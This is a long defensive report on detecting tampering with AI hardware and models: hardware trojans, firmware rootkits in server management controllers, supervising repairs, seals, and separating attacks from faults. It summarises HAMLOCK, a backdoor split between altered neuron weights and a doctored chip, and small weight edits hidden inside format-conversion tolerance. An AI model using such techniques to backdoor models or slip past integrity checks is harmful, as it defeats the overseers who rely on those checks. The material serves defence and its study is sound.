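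Designers can search for trojans before fabrication without a known-good design to compare against. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) describes software that learns the usual patterns of connection within a design and ranks each element by how far its connections depart from them. Engineers then examine the highest-ranked elements. The software handled designs with up to 9.87 million elements, although the largest modern chips have billions. It is meant to catch trojans inserted by dishonest suppliers of circuit blocks, and cannot detect changes made to the layout or at the foundry.

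VeriChat also works on design files. When the Florida researchers gave it the file containing their own trojan, an automated count found several memory elements that the encryption block did not need. A simulation then showed the key leaking, and a formal check proved that the design could release data it should keep private. The exercise shows that the tools work together, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform on an unfamiliar trojan, because the researchers knew what they had planted.

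Buyers of finished processors have no design file. Attackers tend to build triggers from events that ordinary tests seldom cause, so *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) replaces unguided random testing with programs designed to cause rare events inside the processor. One such event occurs when a program requests an unavailable page of memory while the processor is still busy with another lookup.

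COVERT starts with an open-source processor that runs the same instructions as the one the buyer wants to test. The researchers run ordinary programs on a simulation of the open design and record which internal signals rarely change. A language model then describes the events behind those signals and writes a short program to cause each one. If the program fails, the model receives the error and tries again. The buyer can then run the finished programs on the purchased processor.

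Hasan and colleagues identified 368 events and produced about 500 programs, which they ran on two other processors, one with the same instructions as the open design and one with a similar design philosophy. On both, the programs set off more than 80% of the possible triggers built from the rarest 5% of events.

The method is a large improvement on random inputs, but it has important limits. The two target processors were open-source, so the researchers could look inside and confirm that the events had happened. A buyer could not do this and would have to notice a trojan from its effect. A trigger that depends on one particular 128-bit value in the data would probably be as hard to hit as with random inputs. The method also needs a comparable open design, and NVIDIA does not publish the circuits of its GPUs.

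*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes another method for finished chips, which sorts a chip's electromagnetic readings into statistical groups and checks the pattern for abnormalities. The paper notes that most electromagnetic methods still depend on a golden chip or labelled examples, and buyers normally can't get either.

### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

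An attacker who controls both a model's weights and the chip it runs on can hide part of a backdoor in each. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The researchers changed the weights of at most three neurons so that they gave unusually high values whenever a chosen pattern, such as a small red square, appeared in a picture. On its own, the altered model still classified the picture correctly. On the altered chip, a tiny circuit detected the high values, and another changed the model's final scores to produce the attacker's chosen answer.

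Dividing the work this way keeps both parts small, because the model already does the heavy computation needed to recognise a pattern in a picture, and the chip has to check only a few bits. The extra circuitry took up as little as 0.01% of the chip's area, about the size at which Dubrova and colleagues expect side-channel tests to fail.

In the simplest version, the altered model misclassified every picture containing the pattern when it ran on the doctored chip, but fewer than 1% of them on an ordinary chip, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two established scanners for backdoored models, found nothing wrong with the model because it does not have the behaviour they look for without the doctored chip. Retraining the model did not remove the backdoor.

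Amgain and colleagues argue that testing the chip would also fail, but they did not try it. They estimated the trojan's size and power use with design software, not from manufactured chips. In one of the three designs, the added circuits increased power use by between about 1% and a few percent, which a tester with a good reference might notice.

The attack requires a dishonest chip designer or foundry that also knows the model. In one scenario Amgain and colleagues consider, a company trains its own model and sends it to a hardware firm, which alters the weights while building the chip. Comparing the weights with the original would reveal the change, but the researchers think reading them back from the finished device is practically impossible. In the other scenario, the company downloads a model the attacker has already altered, so its hash would match the published one.

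HAMLOCK applies to specialised chips for edge devices, such as cars, cameras and robots that run their own models. Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose GPUs. The doctored circuit works only if the values of particular neurons appear in known places, which is probably much easier to arrange in a chip designed around one model than in a GPU that runs whatever its owner loads. The company's rack is therefore outside the paper's scope, but the robot could be within it if its manufacturer ordered a custom chip.

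If the robot stored its camera images, the manufacturer could expose this kind of backdoor by replaying them on an ordinary GPU with the same weights. The GPU's answers would differ from the robot's for any image that had set off the trojan. Routine samples of images would probably miss a rare trigger pattern, but replaying the minutes before an accident would take little computation. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's developers, also recommends monitoring a model's internal behaviour while it runs. He expects the trigger mechanism to work with language models on custom chips, which his team is now studying.

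### Whether anyone has found one

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial AI chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents in AI accelerators have not been widely observed, but they point to documented backdoors in other chips, including military-grade programmable chips. In 2012, two researchers in Britain reported an undocumented way into such a chip made by Actel, whose parent company denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. If the access came from a test function the maker had left in, it would be a serious flaw but not tampering.

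In 2015, Dubrova and colleagues reviewed older suspicions about backdoors in computers and in processors' random number generators, which were also unconfirmed. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that AI chips are unaltered, because few buyers take one apart and those who do cannot see some alterations.

None of the laboratory methods is practical for a company with one rack of GPUs. The company can still ask whether NVIDIA compares samples of finished chips with their layouts, and whether NVIDIA's designers avoid cells that look alike. A manufacturer that orders a custom chip for its robot can get the layout, choose the cells, and order spare chips from the same batch for a laboratory to take apart.

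## Supervising repairs, part replacements and upgrades

The first repair makes part of a machine's delivery inspection out of date. When a network card in the company's rack fails, a field engineer has good reason to open a tray, replace the card and load new firmware. Some measurements will then differ from the approved ones, as expected. Staff in a hurry to restore the service may record the new measurements as reference values without checking them, which would approve any malicious change along with the legitimate ones. An attacker may even cause the fault to give a particular engineer access to the machine.

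### From work order to readmission

A repair should start with a work order that names the tray, the fault, the parts to replace and the engineer. Someone other than the engineer should sign it. If staff later find that a tray was opened without a work order, they can treat that as an alarm.

Staff then move the model's workload to other hardware and set the verifier to stop sending the tray its decryption key. Switching the tray off clears the weights from its memory, and the copy on disk stays encrypted. If the engineer needs to log in to the management controller, giving them a temporary account that expires the same evening is safer than sharing the permanent password.

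Before the engineer starts work, staff collect a fresh attestation report, the firmware versions and the parts' serial numbers. They photograph the boards as soon as the cover is off. Without this record, a company that later found an implant could not tell whether this engineer or an earlier one had fitted it.

An observer watches the work from start to finish, including during breaks. The observer needs a copy of the work order and enough knowledge to notice a departure from it, and should report to a different manager than the engineer does. Apple brings an outside observer to its delivery checks, and Cankaya's proposal for rival states mixes people from different backgrounds, because close colleagues may find it easier to cheat together. A camera above the bench helps to settle disputes, though a hand can hide a very small part from it. An observer can't spot a replacement card that somebody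 altered before it reached the building, so the cards need their own custody records, and the observer should choose one at random from several on the shelf.

Swapping the whole tray avoids much of this. The engineer replaces the faulty tray with a spare that has already passed inspection, without opening either. One spare for the rack's 18 processor trays adds about 6% to their cost. The faulty tray is repaired elsewhere and goes through the same inspection as a new one before it joins the spares. The robot's owner can swap its computer in the same way. myctrl.tools' *Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, a copy of a security control from NIST's catalogue, calls for inspecting equipment that has left an organisation's premises.

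Staff record the parts they took out as well as those they put in. They also remove the old card from the approved list, because a genuine card with a certified identity could help someone bring in a doctored one. The company should keep or destroy the old card.

The new card arrives with firmware already on it. Lyakhov's attack on a server from its own DPU shows that a compromised add-in part can be used to attack its host. Staff therefore reinstall the firmware on the card and on every other device the engineer could have reached, using signed files that the company downloaded itself, not files from the engineer's USB stick.

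After replacing the card, staff measure the tray again and check the differences against the work order. Only the card's serial number and firmware should have changed. If the BIOS measurement has changed too, the tray stays out of service.

After a repair, someone who took no part in it approves the new reference values. They work these out from the vendor's signed files and the work order rather than copying them from the machine. If the vendor does not publish a value, they can take it from an identical tray that the repair engineer has never opened. The old values should expire at once, or somebody could refit the old card and still pass the integrity check.

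The verifier sends the key again only after that. Somebody also has to compare the photographs taken before and after the work, because a device fitted during the visit might forge the attestation report.

### Firmware that survives a new operating system

Administrators often clean up a compromised server by reinstalling its operating system, which leaves the firmware untouched. From 2020 an unidentified attacker exploited this at organisations in Iran, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). The attacker hid malware, now called iLOBleed, in the management controllers of HP servers, where it survived reinstallations and repeatedly wiped the disks. Administrators who tried to update the controller saw a fake update and then a fake new version number. The imitation was flawed because it copied screens that HP had since redesigned.

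In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, a customer reported that HPE, which makes the servers, had replied that it fixed the underlying vulnerability in 2017. A member of Amnpardaz, the Iranian security firm that found the malware, objected that updating an infected controller does not clean it. Many of the servers would also accept an old, vulnerable firmware version in place of the fixed one. HPE's newer controllers could refuse such downgrades only if an administrator switched the option on.

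Rented servers have a similar weakness. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious firmware planted in a rented server's management controller could remain there when the server passed to the next customer. CISA (2025), the US cyber security agency, added a management controller flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It was the first controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The flaw is in MegaRAC, software from the supplier AMI that many server makers use. It lets anybody who can reach the controller over a network take full control without a password, including the power to alter the controller's firmware and the BIOS. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells firmware monitoring, so it has an interest in the subject, but CISA based its listing on evidence of real attacks.

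*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how NVIDIA's security team tested a widely used controller. Working from the firmware without its source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for nine, one of which needed no login. Starting from the controller, the team got into the server's main operating system without a password and showed that it could turn off secure boot. AMI, which had supplied this firmware too, patched the flaws. NVIDIA advises operators to log every change to a controller's firmware and settings. A company can then compare that log with its work orders.

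In August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero disclosed 123 more vulnerabilities in controllers from eight vendors. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, an intruder on an internal network could previously enter about 12% of its controllers without cracking a password, and can now enter roughly a third. Scans also found some 86,000 controllers open to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Repairs can increase this exposure, because a controller that loses its settings may pick up a new address on whatever network its cable leads to, and on some servers the controller shares a network port with the main computer. Staff should check the controller's address before they readmit a server.

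NIST's main guidance on firmware tampering is SP 800-193, which covers protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting those that occur, and recovering from them (*How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, NIST, 2018). Under the draft version, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a device should accept only signed updates, have its firmware checked by a root of trust, and be able to restore a clean copy, for example from a second memory chip. A device too simple to check itself can rely on another device in the same machine that meets the guidelines. A server counts as resilient only if every device it needs to start and run is resilient.

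iLOBleed's fake update screens would not have fooled a separate root of trust, because it would have examined the firmware itself.

The protection step also depends on a signature check that works. A flaw made public in January 2025 let altered firmware pass the check on Supermicro's management controllers. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, recounts how researchers at the security company Binarly defeated the first two fixes. The third round of fixes, in January 2026, appears to hold and also blocks downgrades. However, Supermicro kept the same signing keys, and on one model the new check runs inside the controller's own operating system, where an intruder with full control might bypass it. Ivanov advises comparing an update file's hash with the vendor's published value before installing it. This helps when a company's own staff install the update, but an intruder installing altered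 firmware would skip the comparison.

### Updates as a route for tampering

An update can introduce a malicious change without anyone opening the machine. Regenscheid distinguishes an authentic update, which comes unaltered from the manufacturer, from an authorised one, which the owner has decided to install. A manufacturer's signature proves only authenticity, so old firmware with a known flaw still passes a signature check, as does an old model version.

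Devices with rollback protection store a minimum version number in secure memory and reject anything older (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). This also prevents the owner from going back to an older version. For example, servers with NVIDIA's H100-generation GPUs cannot return to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after moving to 1.8.0 for confidential computing, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), which promotes Eclypsium's products. An operator who found a serious fault in the new version would have to wait for the next one.

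Regenscheid describes a compromise in which a device accepts older firmware if somebody at the machine confirms it, for example by pressing a button. This prevents malware from installing older firmware by itself, but does not stop a dishonest engineer who is repairing the machine. Regenscheid acknowledges this gap and relies on physical security to address it.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if it is bad. The company could update one tray, run it beside the others for a week, and then update the rest. An operator with 10,000 servers might update 10, then 500, then the remainder. This would expose a faulty update or a clumsy malicious one, but not a backdoor that stays dormant until after the trial. The approved records should list the version each server is meant to run. Otherwise both versions will pass the integrity check on every server until the release is complete,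 and an intruder can return an updated server to the old version unnoticed.

Delaying a fix is also risky, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. This happened in October 2026, when AMI published an early fix for a critical flaw in EDK II, the shared code from which manufacturers build the firmware that starts most modern servers. Researchers from Anthropic and Google had found the flaw and planned to announce it in January 2027. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, nobody appeared to have exploited it yet, but each manufacturer still had to adapt the fix to its own products. Installing a new operating system or disk would not remove an intruder who used the flaw. An operator might reasonably cut the trial to a day for a fix like this one.

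A device can require the customer's signature as well as the vendor's before it accepts a change. An attacker who stole the vendor's signing key, or a vendor acting under pressure, could not then change the device alone. Petrie and Aarne propose a version for international agreements, in which AI chips accept an update only if enough parties on a named list approve it, and different kinds of update can need different approvers. A similar arrangement would help an agency under the White House memorandum, since a vendor could not materially modify the agency's system without the agency's approval.

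Customers usually cannot read firmware, so their signature shows only that they meant to install this version on this machine. Requiring it would still stop a silent update or a rollback. But customers would have another key to guard, and one who loses it may be unable to install an urgent fix.

### How well seals work

A broken seal is the cheapest evidence that somebody has opened a machine between authorised visits. A seal may be a label, a wire loop or a small electronic device. It does not keep anybody out, and it is useless unless somebody inspects it.

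Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tried to open and reseal 244 designs of seal without an inspector noticing, and succeeded with all of them (Johnston 2006, *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*). The fastest attack on each design took one practised person with simple tools 1.4 minutes on average, and 43 seconds for the median seal. For the median seal, the equipment cost $5 and the team took 12 minutes to think of the attack. Each extra dollar on a seal's price added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack. Johnston and Warner (2010, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*) report that 19% of the designs play a role in nuclear safeguards.

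The team tested only about 14% of its 393 attacks on people who used the seals. For another third, it had nobody to test against and relied on its own judgement. The seals are also at least twenty years old. But in another of the team's tests, 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than chance at spotting ordinary product packaging that a college student had tampered with by simple methods.

Johnston found that 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, mostly changes to how people fit and inspect the seals. Inspectors improve when they can handle examples of defeated seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) had already reported that users almost never make such changes.

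The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has since adopted a new aluminium and polycarbonate seal etched with a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern with a special lens and check it against reference pictures, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The company could photograph numbered seals on its trays in much the same way. A broken seal without a work order would justify a full inspection, but an intact seal would be weak evidence that nobody had opened the tray.

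### Enclosures and chips that react

Johnston thinks the basic flaw of ordinary seals is that they have to preserve evidence of tampering until somebody looks, which gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. He proposed seals that store a secret when closed and erase it when opened, so the attacker has nothing to repair and cannot restore the secret. Johnston and Warner acknowledge problems with batteries, false alarms and handling the secrets, and complain that nobody is interested in better seals.

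Tamper-sensing enclosures apply the same idea to a whole device. Sensors surround the electronics, and the device erases its keys or disables itself if they detect a breach. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures for AI chips that would need to give outsiders proof of how their owners use them. They argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the aim is only to learn about past use, because inspectors would find out if an owner opened large numbers of them. To enforce rules on future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can remove the controls.

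An enclosure that destroys the chip is a serious nuisance in a data centre. If an operator has 80,000 enclosed GPUs and one in a thousand enclosures is triggered by accident each year, the operator loses 80 working GPUs a year. Enclosures also make repairs harder, so Petrie and Aarne suggest either allowing for regular maintenance or designing the cluster to tolerate some failed chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

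AMD's tamper-resistant Versal TR chips have sensors inside the chip's package. AMD also advertises "cryptographic binding" between the sensor layer and the chip, which TechRadar takes to mean that an attacker could not fit a substitute layer. The chips are variants of ones AMD already sells and fit the same boards, so the robot's manufacturer could design with the ordinary part now and switch later. AMD doesn't call the chips tamper-proof. It limits the protection to specified kinds of physical attack, and its product page doesn't link to the document that defines them. Independent laboratories cannot test the chips until samples arrive in 2027. The sensors guard only the chip, so an implant on the wiring beside it would probably not set them off.

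### What nuclear inspectors do with equipment they have not guarded

Nuclear inspectors face a version of the repair problem whenever they leave a site. They use seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that nobody has tampered with the material or the instruments since the last visit. If the record breaks, they can't rely on the earlier measurements and have to verify again. For instruments, this includes checking the hardware and software against the design documents and measuring a radiation source of known strength. They repeat these checks after a repair.

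Inspections of nuclear warheads are harder, because the host country will not let the inspectors' instruments leave with its secrets, and the inspectors will not trust instruments that the host has handled in private. Arms-control specialists have developed a procedure in which both sides design the instrument together and the host approves several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take one or more of the others home to dismantle.

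If inspectors use one of ten copies and take another home, the host's best plan is to rig five. The inspectors then have about a 28% chance of using a rigged copy and taking home a sound one. Otherwise, the host gains nothing or gets caught. If the inspectors take three copies home, the host's best chance of success falls to about 13%.

A company can use this approach for replacement parts. It can buy several identical network cards from different batches, let the observer choose one for the repair, and send another to a laboratory. It can also send a repaired tray a fixed set of requests and compare the answers with those of a trusted machine, as inspectors do with a known radiation source. Researchers tried a more thorough version on a radiation detector, feeding many varied inputs to a suspect instrument and a trusted one and comparing the outputs, and detected both kinds of tampering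 they tested.

### Five hundred visits a year

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 servers and its engineers open 5% of them each year, or 500 visits. Nobody knows how often such visits include deliberate tampering, but if one in 1,000 does, the provider should expect 0.5 altered servers a year. Suppose also that 80% of the alterations are to firmware and the rest are added or modified parts, that remeasuring the firmware catches 95% of firmware changes and no hardware changes, and that comparing photographs and parts lists catches 60% of hardware changes.

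| Checks after each visit | Unnoticed firmware changes a year | Unnoticed hardware changes a year | Total | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 99% |
| Measure firmware again | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Measure firmware and compare photographs and parts | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 45% |

If tampering is ten times rarer, every expected number in the table falls tenfold, but full reinspection still catches 88% of the alterations that would otherwise go unnoticed. Measuring firmware catches most of them and can run automatically. More than four-fifths of the alterations still missed after that are in hardware. If photographing a server and comparing its parts takes an hour, doing it after every visit takes 500 hours a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. Having an observer at every visit would take 1,000 hours a year if a typical repair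 lasts two hours.

Alterations may come in clusters, which the averages do not show. A dishonest engineer might do nothing for years and then fit the same implant in five servers. If each inspection has an independent 60% chance of finding the implant, all five will go undetected only about 1% of the time. But if the photographs cannot show the implant, all five will go undetected every time. After one discovery, the provider should use its work orders to find and reinspect every machine that the engineer has opened.

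None of this covers the 9,500 servers that nobody had permission to open. If intruders had altered ten of them, a random inspection of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including an altered one. For these servers, the provider depends on locked rooms, cameras, and seals that someone checks.

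## Telling tampering from faults when a check fails

Most failed checks in a large fleet of servers come from updates, replaced parts or worn hardware rather than tampering. Staff who treat every mismatch as an attack will soon be too busy to investigate any of them properly, so it helps to know what the harmless ones look like.

### Innocent causes and their traces

An unrecorded update produces the same new value on many machines at about the same time. Security patches often install automatically, and *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes monitoring systems that report these changes as integrity violations. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruffin and colleagues reproduced this with Keylime, an open-source attestation system for Linux servers. If the new value appears in the vendor's signed list for a later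 version, the update explains the mismatch. The update could still be malicious, since the compromised SolarWinds release was also properly signed.

Replacing a part changes a serial number or one device's firmware on a single machine, and the date of the change should match a work order. If it does, the new value goes through the approval that follows any repair. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that Google replaces 0.5% of its processors and AI chips over their lifetime because of manufacturing defects. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 servers and eight GPUs in each could expect about 400 such replacements over the GPUs' lifetime.

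A bad disk damages a file on one machine while other copies still match. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake (2026)* cites a study by the storage company NetApp that recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches among 1.53 million drives over 41 months. An intruder's edit to one server would also leave a single bad copy, so staff should examine the changed bytes. Disk damage tends to garble or blank a whole block, whereas a deliberate edit leaves plausible values in places useful to the intruder.

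Silent data corruption, in which a chip computes wrongly without reporting an error, is harder to recognise. Mitra and colleagues estimate that it affects about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips, with figures for 11 hardware platforms ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million. Meta (2025) gives a similar rate, about one in a thousand devices. At that rate, the provider with 80,000 GPUs would have about 80 such chips, compared with an average of one altered server every two years in the repair example.

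A faulty chip can give a wrong answer when a checker recomputes a sample, or even compute the wrong hash for an intact file. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults on a data-centre GPU and found that only about 1% of silent errors produced infinity or a value that was not a number. A program would accept the rest as ordinary results. Error-correcting memory does not catch these mistakes, because they happen in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

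Rerunning the work on another machine usually separates a faulty chip from an altered file, because altered weights give the same wrong answers wherever they are loaded, while a faulty chip's errors stop when the work moves to another chip. A faulty chip's errors may also be intermittent. The median defective AI chip in Google's tests made one error in about 45 days of checked running time. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the work that had exposed faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts.

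A chip that has worked for years or passed its tests can still be faulty. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 faulty GPUs and found that testing before deployment caught only 25% of the faults, while 40% appeared around a year after deployment. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs, so the team had to rerun the exact model and data that had triggered the fault. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the selected defective chips that Google sent back to them.

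Like a wear fault, a hardware trojan with a rare trigger would make a chip fail only on particular data. To tell the two apart, staff can run that data on other chips of the same model. A wear fault affects one chip, whereas a trojan added to the design would be in all of them. An accidental design error would also be in all of them, so staff need the manufacturer's explanation before calling a shared failure an attack.

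Some checks fail without any tampering or fault, because machines that work correctly do not always give identical results. In a test cited in *DiFR*, a model answered the same question 1,000 times with randomness set to its minimum and produced 80 different answers. *MarginGate (2026)* reports that changing only the number of requests processed together altered between 0.3% and 0.6% of the tokens (pieces of text) that two Llama models produced. At a rate of 0.4%, about 87% of 500-token answers would contain at least one difference, so a check that compared whole answers would flag most of them.

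The *DiFR* method scores each difference by how much higher the checking machine rated its own token. Harmless differences mostly occur when two tokens are almost tied, so they score close to zero. A changed model keeps producing tokens that the approved one would not have. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect a model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

Converted model files vary in a similar way. Liu and Tsai converted one model on Arm and x86 machines, and the resulting files differed in three of the four formats they tried. In one common 4-bit format, the harmless differences affected 0.22% of the weights and typically moved them about a twentieth as far as the smallest possible change to a stored weight would. That gap makes crude tampering visible, but a checker who allowed for the differences between all the conversion setups Liu and Tsai measured could miss nearly two million small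 edits in a model with 1.1 billion weights.

Liu and Tsai also made a targeted set of edits, each too small to flag, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An attacker can therefore hide changes within a tolerance meant for harmless variation. Standardising the compiler's rounding setting made each of the four formats identical on both kinds of machine, so the robot's manufacturer should standardise it too and treat any mismatch as a failure.

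### Ten alarms a day

Suppose the provider checks each of its 10,000 servers once a day, and an untampered server fails 0.1% of its checks for reasons like these. That makes about ten false alarms a day. Suppose also that one check in 100,000 is on a tampered server, and that the check detects the tampering 99% of the time. In 100 days the provider makes a million checks, ten of them on tampered servers.

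| Over 100 days | Sound servers | Tampered servers | Share that are tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Failed the first check | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Also failed a second, independent check | 1 | 9.8 | 91% |
| Also failed a second check, if one false alarm in ten repeats for the same reason | 101 | 9.8 | 9% |

An alarm from the first check means tampering only about 1% of the time, even though the check is right about 99.9% of the time. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same argument about intrusion detection software. When intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful any detector can be. If a second check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of tampering rises to about 91%, and the provider has to run that check on only ten servers a day.

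These assumptions are generous, because they imply a newly tampered server about every ten days. If the true figure were half a server a year, as in the repair example, tampering would cause only about one in 7,400 first alarms. After two failed checks, the probability of tampering would be about 12%, and a third independent check would also have to fail for it to reach 99%. Nobody knows the true rate, so a provider should be wary of any product marketed as giving a fixed probability that an alarm means tampering.

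### Why a shared root of trust spoils the second check

The jump to 91% requires the two checks to go wrong for different reasons. If staff hash the same driver with another program but compare the result with the same outdated reference value, the check will fail again every time. As the last row of the table shows, even a little repetition of this kind undoes most of the benefit.

Weaknesses shared between checks also help an attacker. In a typical server described in Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the management controller loads the BIOS, where the chain of measurements begins, and a later link in the same chain measures individual files. An intruder who controlled the management controller might therefore be able to falsify both the start-up check and the file check. Two independent checks that each catch 99% of tampering would both miss it once in 10,000 cases, but these two could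 both miss it every time against this intruder.

The second check should therefore start from different hardware. Staff can move the server's disk to another machine and hash the files there, or read the firmware straight from its memory chip with an external reader. To check for a suspected implant, they need the photographs. A second check that shares the first one's root of trust can still reveal a bug in the checking program, but staff should not clear the machine because it passes.

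### From the alarm to the cause

If evidence in the server's memory might matter, staff should first isolate the server without switching it off, because cutting the power erases any weights that an attacker altered only in memory. To isolate it, they send its requests elsewhere and disconnect it from every network, including its management controller's. If the mismatch concerns only a file on disk, switching off destroys little evidence. An implant with its own mobile connection, like those in the Ledger wallets, would keep transmitting with the network cables unplugged, so cutting the power may be better in that case.

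Software can isolate a server that fails a check. In a test described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud (2019)*, Keylime detected an unapproved script in under a second, then revoked the server's network key, which cut its encrypted connections to the other servers. The whole process took about three seconds. A provider with 10,000 servers can tolerate losing ten a day this way, but an unrecorded update might cut off all of them, so the software needs a limit on how many servers it isolates before it calls a person.

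Next, staff preserve the evidence by copying the main memory, GPU memory and logs, and requesting a fresh attestation report. They store hashes of the copies where the server's administrators cannot change them, and start a custody record for the machine. A compromised server may supply false copies, so the hardware is also worth keeping. Reinstalling the firmware to see whether the problem goes away may destroy the only proof of what caused it.

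They repeat the check with a separate tool only after that. If the check passes this time, the first failure may have come from an intermittent fault, or an intruder may have since restored the original files. One pass is weak evidence that the machine is sound, because a chip with the median error rate in Google's tests would pass an hour of testing about 99.9% of the time.

If the check fails again, staff compare the server with others from the same shipment or with the same update. An identical mismatch on all of them suggests a problem with the update or the batch, while a mismatch on only one suggests a fault, a repair or an attack on that machine. Meta automates part of this comparison for the AMD GPUs described in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity (2026)*. The GPUs in a server compare results in pairs, and if one disagrees with all the others, the software takes the server out of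 service. The same test found more than twice as many silent faults on new servers as the manufacturer's tool did.

ByteDance's system splits a group of training machines into two copies, feeds both the same data and compares hashes at a few points in the model. Zheng and colleagues report that the system slows training by about 3% during the search and has handled 40 incidents. Both companies built their systems to find faults rather than attackers. The comparison should include a machine that arrived by another route, like the reference unit at delivery, to help catch an attack on a whole batch. After one confirmed case, staff should also open more machines from the same shipment, since the altered wallets found months before the Ledger thefts were not isolated cases.

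Staff should revoke every key and password the server held as soon as tampering looks likely, because replacing them after a false alarm is a tolerable nuisance. This includes any keys the server used to sign files and the key that decrypts the weights. An intruder may already have copied the weights, which revocation cannot undo.

They then trace what the machine has produced since it last passed a check. If the company checks its rack daily and the model gives a million answers a day, at most a million answers are in doubt, and a sound rack could recompute them from the log in about a day. They should start with code the model wrote and payments it triggered, because other systems may already have acted on them.

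Tracing the affected work is worthwhile even when the cause is a faulty chip. Meta describes a single wrong calculation that left rows missing from the output of a data-processing program. One of its testing systems covers the whole fleet only every 45 to 60 days, so up to two months of work could be in doubt.

Some mismatches will never be explained. The provider should retire those machines without reselling them and record their supplier, shipment and repair history. Several unexplained mismatches that share an engineer or warehouse are much stronger evidence of tampering than any one of them.

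### Who must report, and how quickly

Manufacturers that sell in the European Union have had to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives December 2027 as the date when the Act's wider technical requirements start to apply.

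The definition of a severe incident is broad enough to include much tampering. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it covers anything that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, and anything that has led, or could lead, to malicious code getting into the product. Replaced firmware fits the second description, and an implant that reads secrets appears to fit the first. Separately sold chips and motherboards count as products, wherever the manufacturer is based.

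The manufacturer has the duty to report, so the company with the rack would have to tell the server's maker, while the robot's manufacturer would have to make its own report. It is less clear whether a maker must report one machine that a customer's own technician altered, since the product on sale is unaffected. A single failed check is not yet an incident, but a manufacturer with good evidence of tampering should not wait to report until it knows the cause. In guidance published in July 2026 and quoted by TechTarget, the Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications "progressively" as their investigations advance.

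A proposed US amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would require the government to write a rule about security features meant to show that nobody has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. The rule could require a report whenever those features fail to confirm this, including when there is evidence of tampering. It would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the feature, so a brief malfunction need not lead to a report.

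## Why altered software is easier to detect than altered hardware

Hashing a terabyte of weights takes minutes and gives a definite answer. Inspecting the boards and chips that run the model takes hours or weeks and leaves some doubt. Huang's *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn't Solve the Trust Problem* attributes the difference to the lack of a "hardware hash function" that could show that a machine matches its approved design. Huang once helped build a laptop with openly published designs, and concluded that the openness gave buyers no more reason to trust the unit they received.

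### Files compared with chips

All unaltered copies of a file are identical, so one hash can be used to check every copy. Converted model files can differ in harmless ways, but engineers can usually remove those differences. Unaltered chips vary because no foundry can make two with identical transistors, and an attacker can hide a small change within that variation.

A hash also covers every bit of the file, whereas the physical tests miss some alterations or destroy the chip. Huang estimated that just demonstrating a non-destructive way to check a processor would take tens of millions of dollars and a couple of years. His later infrared method costs far less but shows less detail.

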